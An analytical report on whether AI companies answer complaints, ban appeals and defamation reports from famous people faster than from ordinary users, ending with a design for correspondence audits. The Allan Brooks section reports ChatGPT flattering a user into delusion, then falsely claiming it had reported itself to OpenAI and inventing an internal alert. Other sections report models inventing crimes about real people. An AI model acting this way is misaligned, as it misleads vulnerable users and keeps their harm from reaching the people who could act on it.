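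About 96% of account bans were never appealed, so the overturn rate doesn't show how many bans were wrong. Many of those accounts may belong to spammers who know why they lost access, and others to people who gave up, switched to a competitor or didn't expect an answer. If every reversal in early 2026 was correct and no other ban was wrong, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4% of those it banned. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. It could be higher still, since reviewers can also reject valid appeals. The figures may also mix periods, since someone who appeals in June may get an answer in July.

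Overturn rates from different institutions are hard to compare. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings on social media disputes, but people who take a case to an outside body may have unusually strong ones.

Anthropic's totals are even less informative about status. Suppose 400 of the 398,000 appeals came from well-known people and Anthropic granted 80% of them. It would have granted 320 of their appeals and 41,680 of the others, a success rate of 10.5% for everyone else. A well-known person would have been almost eight times as likely to succeed, but the published rate would still be 10.6% because so few users are famous.

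### Peter Steinberger's ban

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended the Claude account of Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, over "suspicious" activity. He posted a photo of the suspension message on X. The post went viral, and a few hours later he announced that he had his account back, according to AI News' *Anthropic temporarily banned OpenClaw's creator from accessing Claude*, a copy of a TechCrunch report.

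Hundreds of people replied to the post, including an Anthropic engineer who wrote that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw and offered to help. TechCrunch could not tell whether that offer led to the account's restoration, and had asked Anthropic.

The ban was awkward for Anthropic because Steinberger worked for its rival OpenAI. A week earlier, Anthropic had stopped covering OpenClaw under its ordinary subscriptions, so users had to pay separately through its API, which lets other software use Claude. Steinberger had publicly accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open-source software. He said he was following the new payment rule and used Claude only to check that OpenClaw's updates would work for Claude customers. Many readers of his post suspected retaliation, which gave Anthropic a reason to resolve the case quickly whether or not the suspicion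 was fair.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

Two months later, OpenAI restored access for some ordinary users almost as fast. On June 5, it acknowledged that a fault had "incorrectly suspended" some accounts. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that OpenAI began investigating at 13:26 UTC and announced at 19:09 that it had restored access. It found more affected users that evening and declared the incident over early the next morning. OpenAI emailed those affected and worked to correct their subscriptions and credits. Nothing in the updates suggests that anyone had to appeal.

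Some users described a much worse experience. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) wrote that he appealed at once and was automatically rejected, while people who waited got their accounts back. Support told him that it could not review a final decision again. A member of OpenAI's forum staff disputed part of this account, saying that the ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed the case manually. Madbaron's guess that he was banned on a Thursday fits that timing, since the mass suspension was on Friday, June 5. Staff nevertheless confirmed that support could not start a second review.

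If he was right about the sequence, people who appealed promptly were worse off than those who did nothing. Someone with a friend at OpenAI could have learned that a general fix was coming and waited for it.

Kanon0917, a computer science student, reported in *Account Suspension Appeal* losing access at 17:53 UTC on June 5 and then emailing for days without an answer. OpenAI had already identified the fault when the student lost access, so this ban may have had another cause. Zeppeli wrote in *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9* that OpenAI took two days to reject a first appeal and rejected a second instantly.

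More complaints followed around June 25. In the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plans reported sudden bans, and one said that the company had rejected his appeal within 10 minutes. The person who started the thread later got an email in which OpenAI admitted that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, but the account came back without the subscription. Other banned users immediately asked what the successful appeal had said and whether it had included documents.

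*Caught in a False-Positive Wave?* describes the rejection of an API user's appeal within seconds, and *Account Deactivated by Glitched Fraud System Post-Incident* describes a rejection labelled "AI-assisted support". These reports come from the users themselves, some of whom may have broken the rules. A rejection within seconds leaves no time for a person to read the appeal. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in its EU report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations, unless the company has since changed its practice.

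Many posters blamed a fault in OpenAI's fraud detection. OpenAI acknowledged that its abuse and fraud prevention systems had wrongly restricted how much some customers could use Codex, its programming tool. It described the effect as limited and did not link the error to the bans. Forum staff said only that they were investigating the bans.

These complaints suggest that paying more doesn't guarantee a careful appeal. Several people who reported quick or automated rejections had Pro subscriptions, and cucumberEl, in *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, had paid OpenAI for more than three years. The posts can't show whether free users fared even worse. People who need the tool for work have more reason to complain publicly, so they are probably overrepresented on the forum.

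Some users got a reply from a person by posting on the forum. Staff asked Kanon0917 and cucumberEl for their case numbers and followed up with both. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25*, staff told onect (2026) that a specialized team had the appeal but they could not give a timeline. Staff turned others away, including Balakhonov. When chenning_zhu asked for help in *Request for Human Review*, staff pointed to the ordinary appeal form. None of these users appears to be famous.

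### Why Steinberger may have succeeded

Publicity is the most obvious explanation for how quickly Steinberger regained his account. His post reached at least one employee who offered to help, and the company had a reputational problem. Users without an audience describe difficulty getting help. On HACKER Q&A, one banned Claude customer asked whether there was any way to reach a human at Anthropic, and another replied that the form did not help in most cases.

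Steinberger's case may also have been unusually easy to check. Software could flag automated tests of OpenClaw as suspicious, but an engineer who knew who he was would understand them at once. This amounts to a status gap if staff believed him because they recognised his name, since an unknown developer would have needed to prove what they took for granted. But if any developer could have got an equally quick answer by supplying the same public code and payment records, Steinberger benefited from good evidence.

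The viral post probably prompted Anthropic to restore Steinberger's account, but a routine reversal within hours of it is also possible. Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, or roughly 230 a day, and most of those people were presumably unknown to its staff. If an employee was already reviewing Steinberger's account, or Anthropic was correcting a faulty classifier, he could have regained access that day without the post. OpenAI's restoration on June 5 took less than six hours from the start of its investigation, so a wait of a few hours does not prove favouritism. But Anthropic has not published how long its successful appeals take, and its appeals page warns of delays.

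The comparison with ordinary users is also skewed, because people who get their accounts back rarely write about it. Suppose a company wrongly bans 1,000 unknown users and restores 900 within a day. If half of the remaining 100 complain on a forum, but only 1% of the restored users mention their success, readers will find 50 stories of failure and nine of success, and could easily conclude that appeals almost never work. Steinberger announced his ban before he knew how it would end, so everyone who followed the story also heard that his account was restored.

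Publicity can also lead a company to restore everyone. Google's February bans angered many OpenClaw users, including Steinberger. VentureBeat reported that Google first said some of them had not known the rules and would get a way back, but that it had limited capacity and wanted "to be fair to our actual users". On February 27, Google announced that it was restoring everyone it had restricted for using outside tools, though it kept the ban on those tools (PiunikaWeb, 2026). In *Appeal for API access disabled / Lost access to gemini-cli/Antigravity*, Google's staff told users that they had heard the feedback and were starting an automated "unban for all affected accounts". Forum members in *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?* then confirmed that they had regained access.

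A prominent person's complaint can therefore help unknown users if the company looks for everyone affected by the same mistake. It is unclear whether Anthropic did this after restoring Steinberger's account. Its records could show who reversed the ban, when, and whether other accounts flagged for the same reason were restored at the same time.

### Chatbots that send people to journalists

Chatbots now recommend publicity to people whose appeals have not succeeded. Koebler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* that his technology news site received dozens of apparently AI-written requests and tips over a few months. For about two weeks, its staff asked such senders how they had found the site. Everyone who answered said a chatbot had recommended it.

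One of them was a man in Russia who had lost an Instagram account with 13 years of photos. He asked ChatGPT in Russian how to recover it. After discussing Meta's standard review process, ChatGPT suggested contacting journalists, gave him Koebler's email address and wrote the message in English. Other senders wanted help with a faulty Verizon phone service or with Meta accounts they used for work. At least one complained about ChatGPT itself. His ChatGPT assistant had written the email, which had a press release attached.

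404 Media reviewed only a handful of the conversations and did not estimate how often ChatGPT advises people to contact the site, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT Pointed Some Tech Support Seekers to 404 Media, Outlet Says* (2026). The site heard only from people who followed the advice. In a follow-up in Cole's *Behind the Blog* (2026), Koebler said that many of the chats he had seen recommended several journalists, and that some also suggested lawyers or academic researchers.

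The advice could narrow one part of the status gap. Someone with no contacts and little English can now find a reporter's address and send a fluent message within minutes, which used to be easier for people who already knew whom to ask. But reporters have time for only a few cases and generally choose the ones that make a good story, so they are unlikely to pick an ordinary wrongful ban, especially when dozens of similar emails arrive with it. Koebler calls the messages a new type of spam, although he says some raise matters of public concern.

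## Reports of harm, falsehoods and flaws in AI systems

A company can undo a wrongful ban by reopening the account. Stopping a language model from repeating a falsehood about someone is harder, because the model has no entry for each person that staff could correct. The company has to retrain the model, block some of its answers, let it look facts up or withdraw it. Some of these remedies take much more work than others, so a prominent person may get help faster than an unknown one because her problem is easier to fix. Any comparison of how companies treat the two has to account for the remedy as well as the harm.

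### A senator, an activist and Google's Gemma

Gemma is a family of small models that Google offers to developers to use in their products. At a Senate hearing on October 29, 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, told a Google vice-president that Gemma had made up a child-rape accusation against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. The next day she complained in a letter to Google's chief executive that Gemma, when asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, had made up an allegation by a state trooper and supplied links to news stories that did not exist (Blackburn, 2025). She demanded an explanation by November 6.

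Blackburn published the letter on Friday, October 31. Within hours, Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google's post did not mention her letter. The company said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and that it "never intended this to be a consumer tool", according to a TechCrunch article reprinted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025). Fortune's *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (2025) quotes a similar statement that Google built Gemma for developers and researchers.

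Google may have given that reason sincerely, but it would have applied just as well a month earlier, so it does not explain why Google acted that Friday. The remedy was also limited, because developers could still use Gemma through Google's API and Google could not recall the copies they had already downloaded.

Blackburn made this objection in a second letter, published on November 21 in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025). By her account, Google had replied that all language models invent things and that removing Gemma from AI Studio reduced the risk enough. She answered that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, so Google evidently knew how to prevent the problem. One good answer is weak evidence of how Gemini treats other questions, but it undermines the claim that this falsehood was unavoidable. She also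 accused Google of bias against conservatives but gave no comparison with how often its models invent crimes by other politicians.

Starbuck had by then been complaining to Google for almost two years. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court opinion, sets out Starbuck's version of events, which the judge accepted as true only to decide whether the case could proceed. On December 13, 2023, Starbuck posted on X that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist, and tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 he posted again, and a senior director began following his account. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation.

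Google's legal department received notices from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools made about him between August 14 and October 17, including that he had been accused of raping a minor. He sued on October 22. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a Google spokesperson said that most of his claims concerned errors by Bard that the company had addressed in 2023. This appears inconsistent with a lawsuit based on 22 statements from 2025. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case.

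If Starbuck's account is right, his audience got him a reply from a person within a day, but no correction in 22 months. In a study that measured only reply times, he would appear to be among the best-treated complainants.

Google pulled Gemma three months after Starbuck's first legal notice and about a day after Blackburn's letter. The removal also came nine days after Starbuck's lawsuit and two days after the hearing, so Google may have been responding to the letter, the lawsuit and the hearing, and not only to Blackburn's position as a senator. The court had not seen the legal notices, and it's unclear whether they mentioned Gemma.

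### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint to OpenAI

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and gone to prison for 21 years. It gave his home town and the number of his sons correctly, which made the story more believable. The privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. According to that complaint, he had written to OpenAI and received a "template-answer". The published version blacks out the date he wrote, so it doesn't show how long he waited.

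After the case was in the news, OpenAI said it was still reviewing it and pointed to the privacy portal where anyone can request a correction, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*. OpenAI also said the error came from an earlier version of ChatGPT and that web search had since made such errors less likely, according to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*.

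Web search solved most of Holmen's problem. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT stopped calling him a murderer after it began looking people up online, though the false information may remain in the model. OpenAI made that change for all its users, so he would probably have benefited without complaining. Ireland's regulator has taken the lead on his complaint, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

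In April 2024, noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI argued that it could not correct the date and could only block it from appearing in answers to certain prompts. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that OpenAI contacted the person in June, after the regulator had become involved. The case did not reach a complaint-handling unit in Ireland until January 2025.

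### The names ChatGPT would not say

OpenAI had already blocked answers about a few people by filtering their names. In late 2024, internet users discovered that ChatGPT would end a conversation with an error message if certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) traces the practice to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. Hood gave OpenAI 28 days to fix the problem or face a lawsuit, and OpenAI agreed within that time, in April 2023, to filter out the false statements.

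Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* points out that the reasons given for most of the other filters are guesses. The table shows what each person is known to have done.

| Person | Known complaint | Name blocked in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, mayor | Threatened to sue | Yes |
| Jonathan Turley, law professor | Wrote about a harassment scandal that ChatGPT invented | Yes |
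| Guido Scorza, data protection expert | Asked OpenAI to delete his data | Yes |
| Jonathan Zittrain, law professor | None | Yes |
| David Faber | None known | Yes |
| "David Mayer", a name many people share | None known | Yes, by mistake according to OpenAI, which lifted the block |
| Mark Walters | Sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023 | No |

Complaining was neither necessary nor sufficient for getting a filter. Zittrain got one without asking, while Walters went to court and did not. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reports that Turley said OpenAI had never contacted him, so he may have got a remedy without a reply.

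The list can't show whether fame helped people get their names filtered, because the public found the names by trying ones they had heard of. If OpenAI had also blocked the names of 500 unknown people, hardly anyone would have typed them in, and the list would still suggest that OpenAI filtered only prominent people's names.

A filter is also a crude remedy. It affects everyone with the same name, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The filter didn't apply to OpenAI's API, so other companies' products could still repeat the falsehood. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing Turley's and Zittrain's work. A filter would have suited Holmen better, since few strangers have reason to ask about him, but noyb's complaint does not mention OpenAI offering him one.

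### Likenesses in Sora and Grok

When OpenAI launched its video app Sora on September 30, 2025, living people were supposed to appear in videos only if they agreed, but historical figures had no such protection. Users soon made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On October 16, OpenAI and King's estate jointly announced that the company had paused videos of him at the estate's request. They thanked King's daughter Bernice for getting in touch, and the businessman John Hope Bryant and his AI Ethics Council for making room for the conversation. Few complainants have an intermediary like Bryant, who had founded the council with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

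The actor Bryan Cranston had not agreed to appear in Sora, but users generated videos with his face and voice. He took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On October 20, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and Hollywood talent agencies. In it, OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards against imitating people without their consent, and promised to deal quickly with complaints.

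Both cases led to changes that could help other people. OpenAI let the representatives of other historical figures opt out, and the stronger safeguards covered anyone who had not agreed to appear. But a private person who found herself in a video had to report it in the app or through OpenAI's Report Content form, and had no union to negotiate for her. The joint statements came 16 and 20 days after the launch, and neither gave the date of the first complaint. Without that date, or response times for ordinary reports about Sora videos, we can't tell how much faster the famous complainants got an answer.

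Connections do not always help, as the case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, suggests. From late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X used Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images. One of the women was Ashley St. Clair, a writer with a large following on X and the mother of one of Musk's children. She says that X first told her the images did not break its rules and then promised that Grok would stop altering pictures of her, but that more kept appearing. She sued xAI in January 2026.

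On January 9, X restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, the customers worth most to the company. On January 14, it said it would stop all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. The sequence suggests that governments influenced X more than any individual victim did, including one who knew its owner.

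Most of the people in Grok's images were private individuals who had to rely on X's reporting forms. Since May 2026, those in the United States have also been able to invoke the 48-hour removal rule. An experiment with intimate images on X found that the choice of form can determine the outcome of a report.

### Allan Brooks and the report that ChatGPT never sent

On May 6, 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. Over the next two and a half weeks, it convinced him that he had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the codes protecting banks and governments. He warned security agencies, slept badly and neglected his children. On May 24, Google's Gemini told him that the chance of such a discovery was close to zero, and he realised that ChatGPT had misled him.

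Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it had, and that people at the company would treat the conversation as a serious incident. When he asked for proof, it invented further details about an automatic internal alert, according to Futurism. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later studied the whole conversation of more than a million words. He knew that ChatGPT could not report itself when he worked there, but found its claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it now could. The company confirmed that it could not (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*).

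A false promise of this kind is worse than a refusal, because someone who believes the company already has a report has less reason to send a real one. It also favors people with contacts, since Adler could check the claim with OpenAI, while Brooks could only question the chatbot that had made it.

Brooks wrote to OpenAI repeatedly, describing his psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. Adler found the replies largely generic or irrelevant; one offered advice on personalization settings. Support did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team, even though Brooks had recently upgraded to a paid plan at ChatGPT's suggestion.

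Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, quotes one better reply, which a support employee sent after several automatic responses. The employee wrote that the case "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". At least one person at OpenAI seems to have understood how serious the complaint was, but escalation failed because recognising the harm did not bring in anyone with the authority to act on it.

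Only weeks earlier, in April 2025, a user on X had made a much milder complaint about the same tendency, objecting to ChatGPT's flattery. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "Yeah it glazes too much. Will fix." It isn't clear whether that user was well known, so the difference in response may be due more to the public setting than to status. Many other people were also making the same complaint.

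OpenAI could have detected the problem in Brooks's conversation before he complained. Adler ran the company's own safety classifiers on more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. They rated 86% as showing unwavering agreement and 91% as telling Brooks how special he was. Adler says that OpenAI had these tools but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process. A classifier that processes only the chatbot's messages would flag an unknown user's conversation as readily as a celebrity's, and it does not depend on a distressed person writing a persuasive complaint.

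OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT behaves. In August 2025 it admitted that the chatbot had been "too agreeable", according to Psychiatric Times (2025), and that summer it released GPT-5, a less flattering model. ChatGPT now encourages breaks during long sessions and directs people in distress to professional help. OpenAI reported that it had cut poor responses to distressed users by 65% to 80% after working with more than 170 mental health experts. These are the company's own figures, and Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* notes Adler's caution that AI companies prefer to publish findings that reflect well on them.

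These changes should reduce the number of people harmed in the way Brooks was. They do much less for someone who has already been harmed and needs a person to read the complaint. Adler's recommendations included putting enough staff on support and making sure ChatGPT does not mislead users about what it can do, but the improvements OpenAI described to Fortune covered neither.

### Researchers who find flaws

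Unlike Brooks, people who look for flaws on purpose know what evidence to supply, but they face another obstacle, which *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) describes. Finding a flaw in a model often means trying to make it misbehave, and developers' terms of service commonly forbid that. A researcher who reports a flaw may therefore be admitting to a breach, and could lose her account or be sued for it.

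Software security has dealt with reports of flaws for decades, and many companies promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and report what they find. Longpre and colleagues argue that AI developers offer too little of this protection, especially for flaws that are not security holes, such as biased or dangerous answers. As a result, some researchers keep quiet, some post their findings publicly, and others tell only one company about a flaw that affects several. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a central body to pass each report to every developer affected.

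The lack of protection affects some researchers more than others. A well-known professor can email someone at the company before she starts, and reporters will be interested if the company closes her account. A student has neither safeguard. Some developers offer special access, but only to researchers they choose.

Developers reasonably worry that criminals would call themselves researchers. Requiring university credentials could address this, but it would also exclude skilled amateurs and create a new status gap. It is fairer to judge people by their conduct, such as whether they avoided other users' data and reported the flaw promptly.

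In January 2026, HackerOne, the company that hosts Anthropic's form for reporting vulnerabilities, published a standard promise for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it. But adoption is voluntary, and the protection is of little use to people who don't know where to send a report. Longpre's 2026 survey found that many researchers still didn't know this.

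### Which cases are comparable

None of these pairs matches in everything except the complainants' status, but some come closer than others.

| Pair | What is similar | What differs besides status |
|---|---|---|
| Hood and Holmen | OpenAI, an invented crime, a filter that could have stopped it | Hood threatened to sue, and their complaints may be more than a year apart |
| Blackburn and Starbuck | Google, invented sexual offences | His notices may not have mentioned Gemma, and her letter followed his lawsuit |
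| Adler and Brooks | OpenAI, the same question about ChatGPT's abilities | Adler asked the company, Brooks asked the chatbot |
| Blackburn and Holmen | An invented crime | Company, country, legal route and remedy |
| Cranston and St. Clair | A well-known person's likeness | Company, severity and a union's support |

The most informative comparison is between Hood, who got an individual remedy, and Holmen, who got a template. The most likely explanations for the difference are the office Hood held and his threat to sue. Severity cannot explain it, because Holmen was accused of murdering his children, which is far worse than the bribery Hood was accused of. Ease of repair can't easily explain it either, since OpenAI was still using name filters in late 2024.

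The effect of a complainant's standing is hard to separate from the effect of a legal threat, because a threat is more credible from someone who can afford a lawyer and whom newspapers will quote. An investigator who treated legal threats as a neutral feature of the complaint would miss part of the advantage that money and prominence bring, but ignoring the threats could mean mistaking ordinary caution about being sued for favouritism. A better test would compare people of different standing who made the same threat. Walters sued and got no filter, which suggests that a legal threat alone was not enough to get one.

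The comparison between Blackburn and Holmen is the most striking, but it is also the least useful because the remedies were so different. Google could quickly remove Gemma from one website without correcting anything, whereas Holmen wanted OpenAI to change what its model had learned. He might have received a template reply even if he had asked Google to take down a little-used developer tool, but his case can't show that.

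Even Holmen and Brooks are unusual among ordinary complainants. The public knows about Holmen because noyb took up his case, and about Brooks because he told his story to the New York Times and a former insider read the transcript. People who got a template reply and gave up do not appear in any of these comparisons.

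## Testing a complaint channel from outside with matched complaints

A correspondence audit provides the comparison that real cases lack. Researchers send an organisation messages that are identical except for the sender's identity, which they assign at random, and compare the replies. Because the messages that appear to come from someone important are chosen at random, a difference in replies too large to be chance must be due to the identity. Academics and US government agencies have long used the method to look for discrimination by employers, landlords and officials.

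Nobody appears to have published such an audit of an AI developer. CCDH's 20 reports to OpenAI are the closest example, but they all came from one invented teenager, and the only reply took a week. The best guides to running such an audit are therefore studies of public officials, airlines and social media.

### Race, class and donations

For *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?* (2011), Butler and Broockman emailed 4,859 US state legislators in October 2008 to ask for help registering to vote. Some emails came from "Jake Mueller" and others from "DeShawn Jackson". Almost everyone called Jake is white, and almost everyone called DeShawn is Black. When the email did not mention a political party, 60.5% of legislators answered Jake and 55.3% answered DeShawn (p = 0.04).

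This average combined two opposite biases. White legislators in both parties favoured Jake by about seven percentage points, while minority legislators, nearly all of them Democrats, favoured DeShawn by about 16. A support team could be similarly split if one reviewer defers to well-known people and another resents them, so an auditor should record who signs each reply.

Butler and Broockman also tested one explanation for the gap, that Republicans might have ignored DeShawn because they assumed he was a Democrat. Some emails therefore asked about voting in a particular party's primary. Among Republican legislators, the gap was 8.1 points when the email named no party and 4.8 points when it did. Assumptions about party may explain part of the gap, though the drop was not statistically significant. An auditor of an AI company can use the same technique. If staff might favour a professor because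 they expect her complaint to be better documented, the auditor can include equally good documentation in every complaint and see whether the gap remains.

Results like these can change with time and place. Rivera-Burgos and Rubio, in *Responsiveness to Coethnics and Cominorities*, later ran a similar test on state legislators and found no average difference in replies to Black and white constituents, but fewer replies to Latino constituents.

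Social class is closer to status than race is, but the evidence on class points the other way. Carnes and Holbein (2019), in *Do public officials exhibit social class biases when they handle casework?*, ran four experiments with requests from people who seemed either richer or poorer.

| Recipients | Request | More affluent sender answered | Less affluent sender answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 state legislators | Help registering to vote | 64.0% | 65.5% |
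| 170 state legislators | A meeting or phone call | 40.0% | 42.4% |
| 719 school principals | Information on music and art programs | 29.6% | 29.1% |
| 3,433 mayors | Whom to call before digging | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| All four experiments | | 15.8% | 16.6% |

Together, the experiments rule out an advantage of more than 1.32 percentage points for affluent senders. The mayors showed no preference even though the messages they received had the sharpest contrast between senders' jobs, such as dentist and farm worker.

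Campaign donors, by contrast, did get better access to members of Congress. Kalla and Broockman found that 18.8% of the groups described as donors met a senior staff member or the member of Congress, compared with 5.5% of those described as constituents. One possible explanation is that a donor can help a politician, whereas a dentist who asks about landscaping has no obvious way to do so. Another is that a meeting may take an hour of a chief of staff's time, while telling someone whom to call takes a minute. Carnes and Holbein did ask legislators for a meeting, but with about 85 legislators in each group, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 21 percentage points or more. Jenkins and colleagues' null result with records requests fits the second explanation, since officials had to answer those requests anyway.

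If either explanation is right, auditors of an AI developer should ask for something scarce, such as a decision by a person with authority. The high-status senders should also be people who could harm the company if displeased, for example because they have an audience. Auditors who ask how to change a password may find equal treatment even at a company that favours high-status senders on harder requests.

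### What follower counts and legal notices can change

On Twitter, staff could see how many followers each complainant had. The airline study by Gunarathne and colleagues understates how strongly follower count was linked to replies. Its headline figure, 5.5% higher odds of a reply for each 2.7-fold increase in followers, treats a coefficient from a probit model as if it came from a logistic regression. The logistic regression that the study reports as a check gives 9.2%. If someone with two hundred followers has a 46% chance of a reply, someone with two million has a chance of about 66% using the 9.2% figure, compared with 58% using the 5.5% figure.

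Reply speed followed a different pattern, increasing with follower count only above about 600 followers. A quarter of the complaints came from customers with that many. An audit that compared senders with 50 and 500 followers would probably have missed the difference in speed.

In the logistic model, tweets with offensive words also had 35% lower odds of a reply, about the same reduction as having 1/125 as many followers. If an auditor's complaints from "famous" senders are even slightly more polite than the rest, the audit may measure the effect of politeness instead of status.

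Which form a complainant uses can have a larger effect than anything in the message. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used AI to create nude images of five women who do not exist and posted 50 of them on X from ten new accounts. They reported the images in the women's names, half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

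The penalties differed as well. X temporarily banned the five accounts reported for copyright infringement but did not penalize the five reported under its non-consensual nudity policy, even though that policy called for the immediate and permanent suspension of the original poster.

X handled images of the same woman in batches, so the 25 reports in each group were not 25 independent tests. But even if only the ten accounts count as independent, a split of five against none would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The forms' different requirements are a more serious problem. The nudity form required official identification and the copyright form did not, so X may have discarded nudity reports from people whose identity it could not verify. The copyright notices also contained more text, because a short version had failed in a pretest.

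Li and colleagues did not vary the complainant's status, but their results suggest that status could matter indirectly. Someone with a lawyer is more likely to learn that a copyright notice works. Only the copyright owner, usually the person who took the picture, can file one, and X passes the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the picture.

*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes the lead researcher's conclusion that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." This can now be tested because, since May 2026, platforms that ignore valid reports of intimate images have risked penalties of $53,088 per violation under the Take It Down Act. If legal pressure explains the difference, repeating the experiment should produce much faster removals through the nudity form.

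### Choosing a channel and writing the complaints

Researchers auditing public officials send one message to each of thousands of people. When they audit an AI developer, they send hundreds of messages to the same support team, which makes the audit harder to hide and the replies harder to treat as independent.

The auditor should begin by going through every form without submitting anything. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) did this for intimate-image reports on seven platforms, recording the wording, the categories and the information required. They found inconsistent categories and several routes for the same complaint. If high-status complaints go through one route and ordinary ones through another, a difference in response could come from the route rather than the complainant's status. Subscription plans create the same problem, since paying Anthropic customers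 can reach people whom free users cannot.

Appeals against bans are the hardest complaints to test from outside. Anthropic's appeal form can only be reached by logging in to a banned account, and an auditor can't honestly get hundreds of accounts wrongly banned. If the auditor broke the rules on purpose, the bans would be justified. Reports of dangerous answers, product faults and false statements about people are more suitable, because an auditor can find real examples of each.

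The complaints should describe real faults, for ethical reasons and because staff may try to reproduce them. An auditor could collect several hundred different faults and ask raters who don't know the planned sender identities to score each fault for severity, urgency and strength of evidence. She would then pair faults with similar ratings and toss a coin to decide which fault in each pair comes from the high-status sender.

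The two complaints in a pair do not need identical text, because with enough pairs the coin tosses balance the remaining differences. Using different faults also avoids the common mistake of sending one complaint 400 times under different names. Staff or software would probably notice the copies and merge them, or the company would fix the fault after the first complaint, leaving nothing to fix for the rest. Li and colleagues tested for this risk on X before their study and found that reporting one image did not lead to the removal of its duplicates. An auditor should run a similar pretest at the company she is studying, using a few complaints that she leaves out of the main analysis.

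### Choosing status cues

A status cue has no effect unless the recipient sees it. A complaint on a social network comes with a profile and a follower count, but a web form may give staff only a name, an email address and the text. If an auditor builds an account with 100,000 followers but complains through such a form, staff may never learn about the followers, and the audit could find no gap even at a company that consistently favours influencers. The auditor therefore has to put the cue in the complaint itself, for instance in the signature, the email domain or a sentence about the sender's work.

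The status cue should also leave the complaint's credibility unchanged. A professor of computer science has high status, and staff may also reasonably expect her to describe a software fault accurately. If she gets a better answer, the auditor cannot tell whether staff responded to her rank or her expertise. "Television presenter" is a better choice for most complaints about a chatbot. A threat to publicise the problem should be a separate experimental condition, because anyone can make one.

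Even careful studies have had trouble varying status alone. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that mentioning donations may have suggested that the group cared more about the bill. In Carnes and Holbein's experiment with school principals, the less affluent parent's email had an extra paragraph about food stamps and free school lunches, so the emails differed in length and in how much help the family seemed to need, as well as in class. If principals looked down on poor parents but also felt sorry for them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

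A pretest can detect many of these problems. The auditor shows a panel the complaints, formatted as support staff would see them, and asks how prominent, expert, honest and angry each sender seems and how serious the reported problem is. A good cue changes the ratings of prominence and leaves the other ratings roughly the same. Each name should appear equally often in both groups, because names also suggest race, sex and age.

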